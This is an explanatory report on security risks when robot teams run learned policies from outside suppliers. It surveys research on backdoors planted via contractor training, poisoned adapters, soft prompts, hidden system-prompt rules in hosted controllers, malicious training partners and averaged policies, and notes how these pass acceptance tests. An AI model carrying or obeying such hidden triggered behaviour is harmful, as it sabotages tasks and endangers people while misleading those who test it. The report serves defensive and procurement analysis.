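# Security risks of third-party learned policies in robot teams and other multi-agent systems

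## Robot teams that run policies made by others

A robot team is a group of machines, such as warehouse vehicles, drones or driverless cars, that share a space and work towards a common result. Engineers once wrote the rules these machines followed, but increasingly the machines run learned policies. A learned policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot observes into what it does next, and is learned from examples or from trial and error. Training one takes data, computing power and specialist staff, and many operators buy or borrow a trained policy from someone who has all three. A third-party policy is one that somebody other than the team's operator trained, hosts or updates. The supplier makes or hosts the policy, and the integrator puts it into the team and is responsible for what happens next.

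A learned policy made by someone else raises some of the same security problems as ordinary bought-in software, but no source code sets out its behaviour. The other robots' policies are also tuned to teammates that behave in a certain way, so a policy that someone has tampered with, or that does not suit its new teammates, can cause damage well beyond the robot that runs it.

As an example, an invented warehouse has eight interchangeable robots that carry goods between shelves and packing stations. Each has a top speed of 2 metres per second, roughly a slow jog, and can run any of four policies. The operator trained policy A in-house, downloaded B and C from two different suppliers, and accesses D over the network on its supplier's servers. Since the robots are interchangeable, only the number running each policy matters. There are 165 ways to divide eight robots among four policies, and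 only one of them has every robot running policy A.

### Policies, shared reward and training together

A robot halfway down an aisle has its camera images, its wheel speeds and perhaps a few radio messages. It has no data on what is behind the next shelf. Roboticists call this local or partial observation, and because a single snapshot says so little, a policy usually works from the history of what the robot has observed and done so far. In symbols:

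π(a | h) = the probability that the robot takes action a after history h

*Is Centralized Training with Decentralized Execution Framework Centralized Enough for MARL?* (2023) gives the standard formal model of a team built from such policies, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process. Its ingredients are a set of agents, the possible states of the world, the actions open to each agent, the chances of moving from one state to another, what each agent observes, and a single reward that all the agents share. In the warehouse the reward might be one point for each delivered crate and minus fifty for a collision, whichever robot was involved. The team's expected reward is then

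J(π₁, …, π₈) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where rₜ is the team's reward at step t, γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E stands for the average over everything that chance might bring. Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning adjusts all eight policies by trial and error so as to raise J.

J depends on all eight policies jointly, and no part of it belongs to a single robot. A policy can therefore be scored only alongside seven specific others. If an integrator replaces π₃, J may fall even though the other seven policies are unchanged and the new π₃ did very well in its original team.

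Developers mostly train such teams together and then let each robot act alone. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025), a survey, describes this as the dominant arrangement in current research and applications, and lists robot swarms, autonomous vehicles and groups of drones among its uses. Amato, in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), calls the idea "quite vague" and defines it broadly: training may use any information or coordination that the agents will lack in operation. This can include the other agents' policies, and often includes a centralised critic, a second network that estimates how well the whole team is doing and guides updates to each robot's policy. The critic is not used in operation, when each robot acts on its own history.

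Robots trained together tend to learn shared conventions that are arbitrary. For example, eight robots might all pass on the left in a narrow aisle, although nothing in J favours left over right. A policy from another supplier might just as reasonably pass on the right. If robots with these two policies meet in an aisle at full speed, they approach each other on the same side at 4 metres per second.

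To solve this by retraining the policies together, someone would need to hold all of them at once. The transportation survey notes that central training may be infeasible where privacy is critical, which seems to apply to suppliers who keep their weights (the numbers that training sets inside a network) secret. The policies in a mixed team may well run together for the first time on the warehouse floor.

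### Models that turn images and words into movement

Many of the policies now on offer descend from large language models rather than from team training. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces them to two Google systems from 2023. PaLM-E was a language-model planner that took in images and text and produced English commands such as "move the blue block to the left", which a smaller model on the robot turned into motion. RT-2, which followed a few months later, did without the smaller model. It received a camera image and a written instruction and returned a short string of numbers that set the position, rotation and opening of the robot's gripper. The arm moved a few inches, the model received a new image, and the cycle repeated, dozens of times for some tasks. Google called this a vision-language-action model, a name still in use.

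*SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security and privacy in robots that run such large pre-trained models, places the two designs in one pipeline. A perception module produces observations, a planning module turns the instruction and observations into a plan, a policy module turns the plan and observations into an action, and a control module converts the action into motor commands. Language models usually serve as the planning module, while a vision-language-action model does the work of both the planning and policy modules. This matters to the integrator because a person or program can check a planner's output, which is a sentence, before anything moves, whereas a model like RT-2 outputs the movement directly.

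These models usually learn by imitating demonstrations. The tasks Lee lists from RT-2's training, such as picking up objects and opening drawers, are ones a robot does alone. A policy trained on such tasks may have no conventions for working with teammates, which is a different problem from having the wrong ones.

### Four forms of dependence

The most open way to distribute a policy is to let users download it. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (November 2026) announced a 27-billion-parameter robot model under a licence that permits commercial use. The model can run on a computer aboard the robot, and one launch partner has used it on a two-armed warehouse machine. Users can retrain the whole model or train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour without altering its original weights. Runway argues that openness lets hardware makers "run, inspect and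 adapt" the model on their own terms. The release supports this by including the weights and the code for running and fine-tuning the model, but it does not list the training data.

Another company may also have modified a policy before an integrator downloads it. In December 2026, Multiverse Computing presented two versions of Physical Intelligence's policy π0.5 that are about 60% smaller than the original. According to the firm's results, reported in EconoTimes' *Hugging Face blog reports smaller Ash robot models fit on board*, the smaller versions ran on an onboard computer where the original ran out of memory, and they scored higher on simulated tasks. An integrator who installs one depends on both companies, and Multiverse has changed the model that Physical Intelligence tested.

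A hosted policy stays with its supplier, and the team sends it observations and gets actions back. Physical Intelligence opened such a service in October (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). The customer uploads data, starts fine-tuning on machines the supplier manages, and runs the result through a hosted gateway. The company presents its ability to update the underlying models rapidly as a benefit, but these updates are also the main hazard for a team whose other members have adapted to the old version.

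A remote server can run a robot's policy with little added delay. Modal, a cloud company that runs Physical Intelligence's models, puts the added network delay at 10 to 15 milliseconds, in which a warehouse robot at top speed travels 2 or 3 centimetres. A dropped connection is more serious, since the same robot travels a metre in half a second. Physical Intelligence says that some early users had trouble with connectivity.

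Military aviation has the clearest example of a vendor's module that the buyer can swap. The US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft are uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. According to Host (2026), in *USAF's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, the service bought the airframes from General Atomics and Anduril in June and made separate awards to other companies for the autonomy software. By then it had begun flight tests with RTX Collins software on one maker's aircraft and Shield AI software on the other's, both through a government-owned interface. Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, which describes that interface standard, promises swaps between platforms "in hours rather than months", and one US drone has already changed its autonomy software in mid-flight. Such software may mix learned policies with hand-written rules, but the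 buyer's position is much the same either way. The standard has one safeguard worth copying, which is that it keeps mission software separate from safety-critical flight systems (Smith, 2026, *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy*).

The last form is easy to overlook because nothing from the outsider is installed on the robot. Amato's textbook *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that central training typically takes place in a simulator and may use the policies of other agents that are absent later. Some of those agents can come from outside. Suppose the operator trains policy A with borrowed partners so that it learns to cope with unfamiliar agents. A then keeps whatever it learned from them, including any bad behavior, but an inventory of the installed software would list A as developed entirely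 in-house.

| Form of dependence | What the integrator can see | What it can fix | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights or adapters | Every weight (white-box access), but often not the training data | Its own copy, by retraining, editing or refusing updates | A frozen copy, offline, as often as it likes |
| Hosted policy | The observations it sends and the actions it receives (black-box access) | Its own fine-tuning data, and the limits it sets around the actions | Whatever version the supplier is serving that day |
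| Swappable vendor module | The interface, plus whatever the contract opens up | The choice of vendor; repairs inside the module are the vendor's work | The module in its own simulator and on its own machines |
| Outside training partners | The partners' behaviour during training, and its own policy in full | Its own policy, by retraining with different partners | Its own policy with partners it never trained with (cross-play) |

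The categories in the table can overlap. Praxis-1 is a download that another company also offers as a hosted service, and a vendor's module may call a server. Because one brand name can cover several arrangements, an integrator should classify the one it actually has.

### Why operators accept the dependence

Operators use policies made by others mainly because training data is hard to collect. For RT-2, Google built three test kitchens, bought 13 robots and had people steer them by remote control through more than 130,000 tasks over 17 months, according to Lee. Few warehouse operators could do that, and fewer would want to repeat it for each new model. NVIDIA, which began offering its open GR00T 1.7 model through a shared robotics library in 2026, likewise says that costly and fragmented resources hold developers back.

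Much of the missing data has since become public. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the largest model-sharing site, counted 1,145 robotics datasets there in 2024 and 26,991 in 2025, more than in any other category. It also found that individuals and small groups increasingly adapt and redistribute other people's models, and so now shape much of what ordinary users can run. About half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. An integrator who picks one of those can't assume that someone else would have noticed a fault.

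Fleet operators also have few engineers, typically one or two for dozens of robots, according to *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026). A firm of that size won't run its own training cluster, and with the hosted service it doesn't have to. Almond, a small robot maker and early user of Physical Intelligence's gateway, had a robot smoothing metal parts after four days of work with the gateway. Hosting also removes the need for a powerful graphics processor on every robot, which Modal says is required to run the models locally.

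Operators also fear being locked into one supplier. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* gives breaking "vendor lock" as a purpose of the new standards, and Hugging Face makes a commercial version of the same argument for open models. Here security and economic interests conflict. An operator who can change suppliers in hours has a remedy against a bad one, but will also face many more changes of policy, each of which somebody ought to check.

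A customer quoted by Physical Intelligence reports higher throughput and reliability with each of three successive generations of the model, so warehouse managers have good reason to want the updates. But each generation was a new policy, and test results for the first are weak evidence of how the third will behave.

### Suppliers, contractors and the owners of teammates

The simplest case is a malicious supplier, which is also the one integrators tend to picture. The supplier chooses the training data, the training objective and which saved copy of the weights to release, so it can build in a backdoor, which is behaviour that stays dormant until a chosen condition appears. Gong and colleagues distinguish such malicious fine-tuning from data poisoning, in which the attacker only plants examples in data that someone else will train on. They consider both attacks limited in practice because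 the attacker typically needs white-box access and control over the training pipeline. An outsider would struggle to get these, but a supplier normally has both. Attacks that seem far-fetched from outside hackers therefore deserve more weight in procurement decisions.

An honest supplier can deliver the same harm after a breach. Qin and colleagues, who study "app stores" for robot skills, list four kinds of package that an operator wants to keep out: one from a rogue publisher, one altered in transit, one from a publisher whose key the operator has revoked, and an old version with a known weakness, resent under its genuine signature. Signatures and attestation, which is cryptographic evidence of what a machine is running, help against these but not against an insider who holds a valid key and uploads malicious code. Qin and colleagues place that threat outside the scope of their system. A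 breached supplier differs from a malicious one mainly after the attack, when it wants the fault found and the integrator can ask it for logs, clean copies and a repair.

A contractor that trains a policy to order works more closely with the customer and learns its tasks, sites and data, and quite possibly the acceptance test. For example, Physical Intelligence is developing a custom model for a wheeled humanoid from Robot.com, a delivery-robot company that had nearly 40 of the machines with about a dozen customers in June, according to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026). Nothing suggests misconduct in that case, but a dishonest contractor in such a position could train a policy that passes the acceptance test and misbehaves elsewhere. A hurried contractor might do nearly the same by accident if it stopped training as soon as the policy passed the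 test.

The owner of a teammate doesn't supply anything to the integrator. Suppose the warehouse lets a haulage firm's robot into the loading bay. The firm has no access to policies A to D, but it controls a robot that the other eight observe and respond to, and it may have its own interests, such as getting its lorry loaded first. Engineers call a team member Byzantine if it may behave arbitrarily, through fault or malice, without the others knowing. The integrator can't find out what such a member will do by inspecting the policies the integrator downloaded.

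Supplier carelessness is probably the most common problem, though nobody seems to have measured how common it is. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a Stanford dissertation, lists the ordinary causes of failure in use: constant small variations in the world, conditions that differ from those in training, and errors that compound as each one takes the robot into a less familiar situation. A careless supplier doesn't find out when these start to cause failures, or doesn't tell the customer. Failure rates can be high even without an attacker. Runway's own announcement gives Praxis-1 a success rate of 46.2% over 1,200 episodes of a simulated benchmark called RoboLab-120, against 28.0% for π0.5. Fine-tuning for a particular robot can raise such figures a lot (Runway reports 80.0% on a different test after doing so), but when a policy often fails by accident,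 a deliberate failure is easily mistaken for another accident. An integrator who sees a robot stop in an aisle can seldom tell from that alone whether the supplier was careless or malicious.

### What the team can lose

Correct behaviour comes first because a robot's mistakes can cause physical harm. Qin and colleagues observe that an operator can roll back a bad installation on a server, but one on a robot may damage property or injure someone before it can be rolled back. Besides avoiding crashes, robots in a team must not block one another. A robot that always waits at the same junction can hold up the other seven, even if it never touches anything.

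The warehouse can lose availability without an attack. If D's servers or the network connection fail, every robot running D needs a fallback within a fraction of a second. Over a longer period, the supplier may change its terms, withdraw a version or close. Dina, in *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (2026), reported in October that the company was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion and a new round of at least $1 billion. That much money may well keep the servers running for years, but a service that depends on investors' money carries different risks from one that covers its own costs. An integrator would do well to have a policy on hand that needs no server.

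Losses of confidentiality are harder to notice. A warehouse operator that uses a hosted policy has to send it images of stock, layout and staff, and fine-tuning requires handing over recordings of how the business works. Keeping the weights on site doesn't remove the risk, because a policy can reveal its training data. Gong and colleagues describe work in which researchers inferred, from a vision-language-action model's outputs, whether particular actions or whole trajectories had been part of its training. They also describe how anyone who holds a policy that its maker has tuned to one user can run it and infer that user's preferences. An adapter that the operator trains on its own warehouse and then shares could leak information in the same way.

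Gong and colleagues sort these risks into four layers, each wider than the one before. The model layer covers problems in the foundation model itself, such as its weights, adapters and training updates. The robot layer, which they call the embodied system, covers everything from perception to execution inside a single machine. The supporting services layer includes communication links, cloud servers, memory, outside tools and the supply chain. The governance layer covers regulation, accountability and effects on society. They assign each problem to the layer where it enters, regardless of where the harm appears. For example, a backdoor in B's weights belongs to the model layer even if it causes a collision. A compromised gateway in front of D belongs to supporting services even if D's weights are sound.

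That rule suits an integrator, since a problem can usually be stopped where it enters. The scheme has two weaknesses here. Fewer of the 96 papers that Gong and colleagues coded deal with supporting services and governance than with models and single robots, yet a good part of the risk from outside suppliers falls in those two less-studied layers. The robot layer also covers only standalone robots. Suppose two robots crash because policy C passes on the right where the other seven robots expect the left. The scheme has no obvious place for that crash if every weight is as its supplier intended and every robot and server is working.

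## How hidden behaviour gets into a supplied policy

A policy with a backdoor is two policies in one, and the condition that switches it from the first to the second is called the trigger. In the notation used earlier,

π(a | h) = π₀(a | h) if h contains no trigger

π(a | h) = π₁(a | h) if h contains the trigger

where π₀ is the useful behaviour and π₁ the harmful one. Researchers mostly judge a backdoor by two numbers. The activation rate is the share of triggers that bring out the harmful behaviour, and clean performance is how well the policy does with no trigger present. An attacker wants both to be high, since a policy that does its job badly may not pass an acceptance test.

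Backdoors are possible because training scores a network only on the histories it encounters. Training therefore doesn't penalise an extra rule for some rare history, and a large network has enough capacity to hold one. Ordinary testing is also likely to miss a rare trigger. If a trigger turns up by chance in one test run out of 100,000, an integrator who makes 1,000 runs has about a 99% chance of never seeing it.

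The activation rates below are only loosely comparable because each research group counts success differently. One counts triggers that produce an exact response, another counts harmful steps in a written plan, and a third counts robots that fail to leave a room. All the results come from video games, simulators or laboratory demonstrations, and none involved a robot team in service. They are evidence of what an attacker with a given kind of access could do, but we can infer little from them about how often such attacks happen.

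### Training done by a contractor

A contractor that trains the whole policy can alter what the learner observes, reward the wrong behaviour, or write the behaviour it wants and train a network to copy it. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies a much weaker attacker, but it tests two older attacks of this sort for comparison. In TrojDRL, the attacker edits the learner's observations and rewards during training. In BACKDOORL, the attacker prepares examples and trains the policy to imitate them. In a simulated boxing game, 99.1% of triggers worked on the TrojDRL policy and 93.6% on the BACKDOORL policy.

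Without triggers, the two policies scored 85.3 and 81.3 points. A customer would have trouble interpreting those scores, because the contractor did the only training run and there is no honestly trained copy for comparison. An operator that trains even a modest policy of its own for the same task has at least some basis for comparison.

The vision-language-action models described earlier are harder to attack in this way because images, words and movements are closely entangled inside them and a task runs over many steps. *BadVLA* (2025) describes what it calls the first backdoor method designed for these models, which gets around the difficulty by splitting training into two stages. The first stage changes only the perception part, so that the model represents images containing the trigger slightly differently from other images. The second stage freezes perception and trains the part that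 chooses actions on clean data alone, which preserves performance on ordinary tasks and means that a customer who inspected this data would find nothing wrong with it.

A contractor can also put the backdoor in a part that never chooses an action. Some robots use a world model, a network that predicts the result of each possible action, and a separate planner that picks the action with the best predicted result. Even a sound planner can choose badly if the world model's predictions are false. *When the World Lies* (2026) describes a poisoned world model that steered the planner's choice in four simulated tasks, from moving an arm to pushing objects. On three of them, clean success stayed within the variation observed between training runs.

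### Adapters and modules added to a sound model

Most integrators will add something small to a well-known model rather than commission a whole policy, and an attacker may need to control only that small part. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) lists places where someone could tamper: saved model versions, adapters, the wrappers around online services and the scripts that join everything together. Gong and colleagues add the example of a tampered package of SROS2, the security tools for the widely used robot software ROS 2.

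Adapters are a particular worry because people share them freely. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), malicious adapters can spread quickly, and their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. The survey also describes an attack that starts from someone else's published adapter and needs none of the original training data. It reports that a backdoor can survive when a user fuses a bad adapter with a good one, and that the fused adapter still does the good one's job. An adapter's popularity is therefore weak evidence that a particular copy is safe.

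*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) shows that a poisoned language-model adapter can change how a robot moves. In the system tested, a language model turns an instruction into a command in a fixed format, with numbers for speed, turning and duration, which ROS 2 passes to the robot. The attacker made the adapter but had no control over the robot's software, its network or what users typed. Averaged over four language models, about 83% of triggered instructions made the robot do what the attacker had chosen instead of what the user had asked. The tests used a simple simulator and a small robot car.

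After the poisoning, the model's accuracy on ordinary instructions was above 93%, down from nearly 100%. An integrator that had measured the unmodified model would probably notice the drop, but one that had seen only the adapted version might well attribute the errors to the usual unreliability of language models.

A second version of the attack failed. The poisoned model produced a wrong instruction in plain words, which the software then prompted it to convert into a formatted command. At that step the model generally reverted to the user's original request, and the robot behaved correctly. To control the robot, a backdoor had to affect the formatted command that the motors' software reads. Xie and Wei-Kocsis also tried having a separate language model compare each command with the user's words. This cut the attacker's success rate to about 20%, but raised the response time from under one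 second to eight or nine, long enough for a warehouse robot at top speed to travel 16 to 18 metres.

An even smaller addition, a soft prompt, can also carry a backdoor. A soft prompt is a short block of trained numbers that adapts a language model to one kind of work without changing its weights. Robots that use a model on a remote server often send one with their requests. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) puts backdoors in the soft prompts of household robots. The attacker either supplies the training examples or has access to the tuning, but can't tamper with the robot or the central model. On seven open models, between 97.3% and 100% of the harmful steps appeared in the plan when the instruction contained a trigger word. The study didn't test any proprietary models.

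Once the robot is in use, the attacker still has to get a trigger word into its instructions. This is hard in a closed warehouse and much easier where the public can talk to the robot. The trigger in Xie and Wei-Kocsis's study, however, was an everyday phrase that an innocent user might type.

*MuTRAP* reports a clean accuracy of at least 99.4%, but that figure only measures how rarely harmful steps appear in ordinary plans. The paper separately reports how often the plans worked on six household tasks in a simulator. For all five models tested, the average success rate was slightly higher after the attack than without it. An integrator looking only at the average would therefore have seen a small improvement, even though success on single tasks changed a great deal in both directions. With Llama-2-7B, success fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on one task and rose from 4.7% to 50.8% on another. Some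 of these changes may be due to chance differences between training runs.

A backdoor is easier to detect when its triggers are poorly chosen, because unrelated words can also set it off. When the team planted ten hand-picked triggers, the robot's planner produced the harmful plan for up to 71.6% of inputs that had an unrelated word in the trigger's place. Choosing the triggers more carefully cut this to 2.5%. Even at that rate, a tester who added odd words in the right place to 200 instructions would set off the backdoor about five times, though somebody would have to read the plans to notice.

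Al Nahian and colleagues also demonstrated that a real robot arm would carry out a harmful plan with toy props, but they gave no success rate.

An attacker can also supply an extra module. In many robot arms, a language model works out which objects an instruction refers to, and a vision model then finds them in the camera image. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Robot Collapse*, placed a malicious module between the two. It passes the list of objects on unchanged unless it detects a trigger in the scene, in which case it alters the list and the vision model finds the wrong object. The paper suggests that a warehouse or laboratory might buy such a module as a service to make its robots' perception more reliable.

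In simulators, the three main versions of this attack worked 86% to 90% of the time. On a physical arm, the figures dropped to between 35% and 56%, averaged over four vision models. Even without an attack, the arm completed only 59% of the 18 tasks, and a robot that often fails to find the right object will often fail to find the attacker's object too. Attacks of this kind may therefore become more reliable as robots become more competent.

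The integrator would have had some clues. One version of the attack lowered the physical arm's success rate from 59% to 50% even while dormant. On one timed task, the arm took 10.85 seconds with the dormant module installed and 9.81 seconds without it. Both clues are weak, because a harmless extra module would also add delay and errors.

### Instructions hidden in a hosted service

The main versions of the *Robot Collapse* attack required no training. The module was an ordinary vision-language model with the malicious rule written into its system prompt, the text that a provider places before every request. Inspecting the model's weights would therefore not have revealed the rule.

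A company that hosts a robot controller can do the same with the whole controller. In *Silent Sabotage*, Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that receives a summary of a robot's surroundings and a list of its recent moves, and returns the next move. The provider adds a hidden instruction that applies only when the recent moves contain a certain rare sequence. Nothing unusual has to appear in the camera images or in anyone's words, so a filter on images and text would find nothing.

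Simulated four-legged robots had four minutes to find their way out of a room. The tests covered 27 combinations of robot, language model and room, with ten runs of each. Without the trigger, the robots got out in 240 of the 270 runs. With the trigger, they failed in 269, and in the remaining run the robot had left the room before the attack began.

That near-perfect score shows only that a language model obeys an instruction in its prompt, which such models are designed to do, because the researchers wrote the trigger sequence into the robot's record by hand after 20 steps. They didn't measure how often a robot would make those moves by itself. They also ran no trials without the hidden instruction, so the 30 failures in normal operation could be a side effect of the attack or the models' usual failure rate.

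The idea is more troubling for a team than for one robot, although the study did not test teams. A robot's recent moves depend partly on what is in its way. A hostile teammate that blocked an aisle at the right moments might be able to lead another robot through the sequence without sending it a message.

The operator of a hosted policy can't read the system prompt, but it receives every action and can log them. If a robot running policy D stopped suddenly several times for no apparent reason, the operator could check the moves just before each stop. If the same rare sequence appeared each time, it would be hard to find an innocent explanation.

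### A training partner that only plays the game

Even policy A, which the operator trains in-house, could pick up a backdoor if some of its practice partners were downloaded. Liu and colleagues asked whether such a partner could plant one using only legal moves. Their outside agent saw only what any player would see, and it could not read or change the learner's observations, rewards or weights.

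The tests used three two-player video games, Pong, Boxing and Surround. For most of a game, the outside agent played to win. In the main experiments, it had a 3% chance at each step of starting the trigger, a short run of permitted moves. If the learner then happened to respond as the attacker wanted, the agent played to lose for a while, then went back to playing to win.

This works because of how reinforcement learning assigns credit. The learner estimates how much reward tends to follow each action,

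Q(h, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ], starting from history h and action a

and shifts its policy towards actions with a high Q. By playing badly after the right response, the outside agent raised Q for that response and never touched the reward function. The learner's estimate was quite accurate, too. Against that opponent, the response really did pay.

The table gives the results for one of the two learning methods in the study. A network "without memory" takes only the last ten frames of the game as input, while one "with memory" also keeps information from earlier frames. The last three columns give the learner's average score when trigger moves make up 0%, 10% or 30% of its opponent's steps.

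| Game | Network | Triggers that worked | Score, no triggers | Score, 10% of steps | Score, 30% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Without memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | With memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Without memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | With memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Without memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
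| Surround | With memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

The headline claim of *Fox in the Henhouse* is an activation rate of over 90%, but only one row of its results, at 91.3%, supports it. The abstract of the version accepted for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, now calls that figure a peak. In Pong and Boxing, networks without memory responded to 31.4% to 35.0% of triggers across both learning methods. Still, the 91.3% is close to the 93.6% and 99.1% that the two contractor-style attacks reached in the same game with far more access.

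Memory matters because the learner has to connect its response with a later reward. Robot teams' policies usually work from a history, so they are likely to be more vulnerable.

The other headline figure, an 80% fall in the learner's score, requires an opponent that spends about 30% of its steps on the trigger. In Boxing with memory, triggers in 10% of steps reduced the learner's score by only 18%. A robot that made odd movements in 30% of its steps would presumably attract attention. But average scores may be the wrong measure for a warehouse, where a single activation at a junction could cause a collision.

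Liu and colleagues describe the attack as stealthy, but their results are mixed. In Pong without memory, the learner's clean score was 18.9 after honest training and 15.3 after training with the malicious partner, a drop that an operator with a baseline would almost certainly notice. However, an attacker could avoid this drop by starting triggers less often. When the partner started them with a 1% chance per step instead of 3%, the clean score was 18.8 and the activation rate was nearly the same, at 33.4%.

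The researchers also compared ordinary training statistics at that 1% level and saw no noticeable differences. Scores matched closely in all three games, but the average length of a game of Surround rose from 1,241 steps to 1,837, well outside their margins of error. An operator that does its own training has these logs and can compare them with those from a second training run without the outside partner, which a contractor's customer cannot do.

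All of this concerns opponents, but robots in a team are supposed to cooperate. Liu and colleagues have only preliminary results for teammates, from a volleyball version of Pong with two players on each side. A teammate can't reward the learner by losing to it, so the malicious agent played badly whenever the learner failed to respond. At the 3% level, 41.7% of triggers worked. The clean score fell from 12.1 to 10.0, and the score with triggers in 30% of steps was 3.3. The test covered one game with one type of network, and it is the result that most needs repeating on something closer to a robot team.

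The attack also depends on the outside agent knowing what the learner just did. In these games, where the whole field is visible on the screen, a separately trained network identified the learner's last action with over 99.5% accuracy. Shelves and limited sensors would make this harder in a warehouse or a realistic simulation of one. The attack still worked when the learner trained against a variety of opponents. Further training with honest partners weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

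The malicious agent in this attack has to track its total reward and switch between playing to win and playing to lose. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this goes slightly beyond what a plain neural network can do, so the agent has to come with some program code. An operator could therefore accept outside partners only as weights for a standard network, without any code, and run them with its own software. This rule also helps against model files that run programs when opened. It may not always work against the attack, because Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra machinery might be hidden in the network's design.

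### Harmless parts from several suppliers

Testing each supplied policy separately assumes that the harm is in one of them. Gao, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, described an attack called Co-Trojan that breaks this assumption. It applies to groups of learners that train separately and every so often pool what they have learned by averaging their policies:

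π(a | s) = (1/N) [ π₁(a | s) + … + π_N(a | s) ]

where N is the number of learners, s is the state of the world and π₁ to π_N are their policies. Several attackers each hide one piece of a backdoor in the policy they contribute. Each policy stays close to normal, and the whole backdoor comes together only in the average.

The paper illustrates this with a maze. If one attacker trains in a maze with an obstacle across the shortest path, its policy takes a long detour, and others in the group may notice and reject it. So two attackers each train with half the obstacle, which leaves the path open and makes their policies look much like everyone else's. A learner that incorporates both policies takes the detour even in a maze with no obstacle, as if the whole path were blocked.

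The victim in this example always takes the longer route, even without a trigger, so a simple test of the combined policy would expose the problem. The general method does use triggers. Gao and colleagues prove that the average of the attackers' policies stays within a fixed distance of the backdoored policy the attackers were aiming for. The proof assumes, among other things, that the backdoored policy changes smoothly as its input changes and that everyone's policies converge to the same optimum, but neither assumption is certain to hold in a real fleet.

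This risk arises when the warehouse operator combines policies from several suppliers, for instance by merging two suppliers' adapters or by training policy A to imitate both B and C. Earlier tests of B and C don't cover the combined policy, so the operator has to test it as a new policy. Running the suppliers' policies side by side, with B on three robots and C on two, doesn't create this risk, because the pieces stay in separate policies.

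### A teammate replaced by an imitation

An attacker who had no part in supplying the original policy can still introduce a backdoor if they can observe how that policy responds. They train a copy, add the backdoor, and put the copy on one of the robots. This takes very little knowledge, but the attacker must be able to change what a robot runs, and that access is hard to obtain.

*IMPOSTER* (Unicorn, 2025), a student project, tried this on a standard simulated task in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. The attacker knew how the simulated world worked and could send observations to the original policy and see the actions it returned, but knew nothing about the policy's weights, training or reward. The project borrows ideas from BLAST, an earlier attack in which the attacker has far more access and a single backdoored agent makes its whole team fail.

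Scores in this task are negative, and closer to zero is better. The original team averaged −117.9, and a team with one plain imitation without a backdoor averaged −124.5. The team with the best backdoored copy averaged −126.0 in normal operation and −143.1 after the trigger. This difference of about 17 points was the largest in the project and roughly one standard deviation, since individual results varied by 16 to 19 points.

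This attack is weak compared with the others in this section. Each average covers 1,000 runs, so the effect is probably real, but in any one run an operator would struggle to tell a triggered traitor from ordinary bad luck. The result would disappoint an attacker who wants a dramatic failure, but might satisfy one who only wants the team to do somewhat worse on chosen days. Imitation also lowered the team's score before any trigger appeared, as including the plain copy lost it 6.6 points. An operator would need many runs to detect a loss that small, but could catch the swap directly by verifying which model each robot is running.

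## How one bad policy makes a whole team fail

A robot's policy chooses actions based on a history that includes its teammates' past positions, their radio messages and whether they arrived when it needed them. If robot 3 in the warehouse starts to behave differently, robot 5's history changes and so do its actions, even though nobody has changed robot 5's software.

Training together strengthens this dependence, because robots that can rely on one another earn more reward. A robot that has only worked with competent teammates has also had no chance to learn how to act alongside a bad one.

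### Four channels for harm

A bad member can withhold work, get in the way, or mislead the others through its movements or messages. In teams run by language models, it can also pass on instructions that the others then follow.

Suppose each of the eight warehouse robots normally delivers 12 crates an hour, or 96 in total. If robot 3 stops in an empty corner, the team loses that robot's 12 crates. If it blocks an aisle that half of all trips need, and there is no way round, the other seven robots also lose half of their 84 crates, and the total loss is 54. A robot can also cause delays without blocking the aisle, by misleading its teammates. It might report a blockage that doesn't exist, or head for a crate and turn away after a teammate has seen it coming and gone elsewhere. Gong and colleagues cite studies in which attacks on robot teams disrupted task assignment, map merging and collision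 avoidance.

This arithmetic gives a rough test of whether withheld work explains a team's losses. If the team loses much more than the bad member's share of the work, something else is probably contributing. The test doesn't suit jobs that need several robots at once, because one missing robot can stop those jobs completely.

### One backdoored agent among eight

The starkest results come from StarCraft, a video game in which two armies fight. In the version researchers use, each learned policy controls one unit. In *BLAST*, Fang, Yan and colleagues (2025) took teams that had trained together and retrained one agent to carry a backdoor, leaving its teammates' policies unchanged.

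They repeated this with several training methods. VDN estimates a value for each agent's actions and adds these up, while MAPPO uses a centralised critic. QMIX gave results close to VDN's. The last column of the table shows how much the team's reward fell. This reward includes points for damaging and killing enemies, even in a lost game.

| Agents in team | Training | Games won, no backdoor | Games won, backdoor dormant | Games won, backdoor triggered | Fall in reward when triggered |
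|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | VDN | 95.6% | 93.7% | 3.1% | 48.6% |
| 8 | MAPPO | 97.5% | 91.6% | 18.4% | 43.3% |
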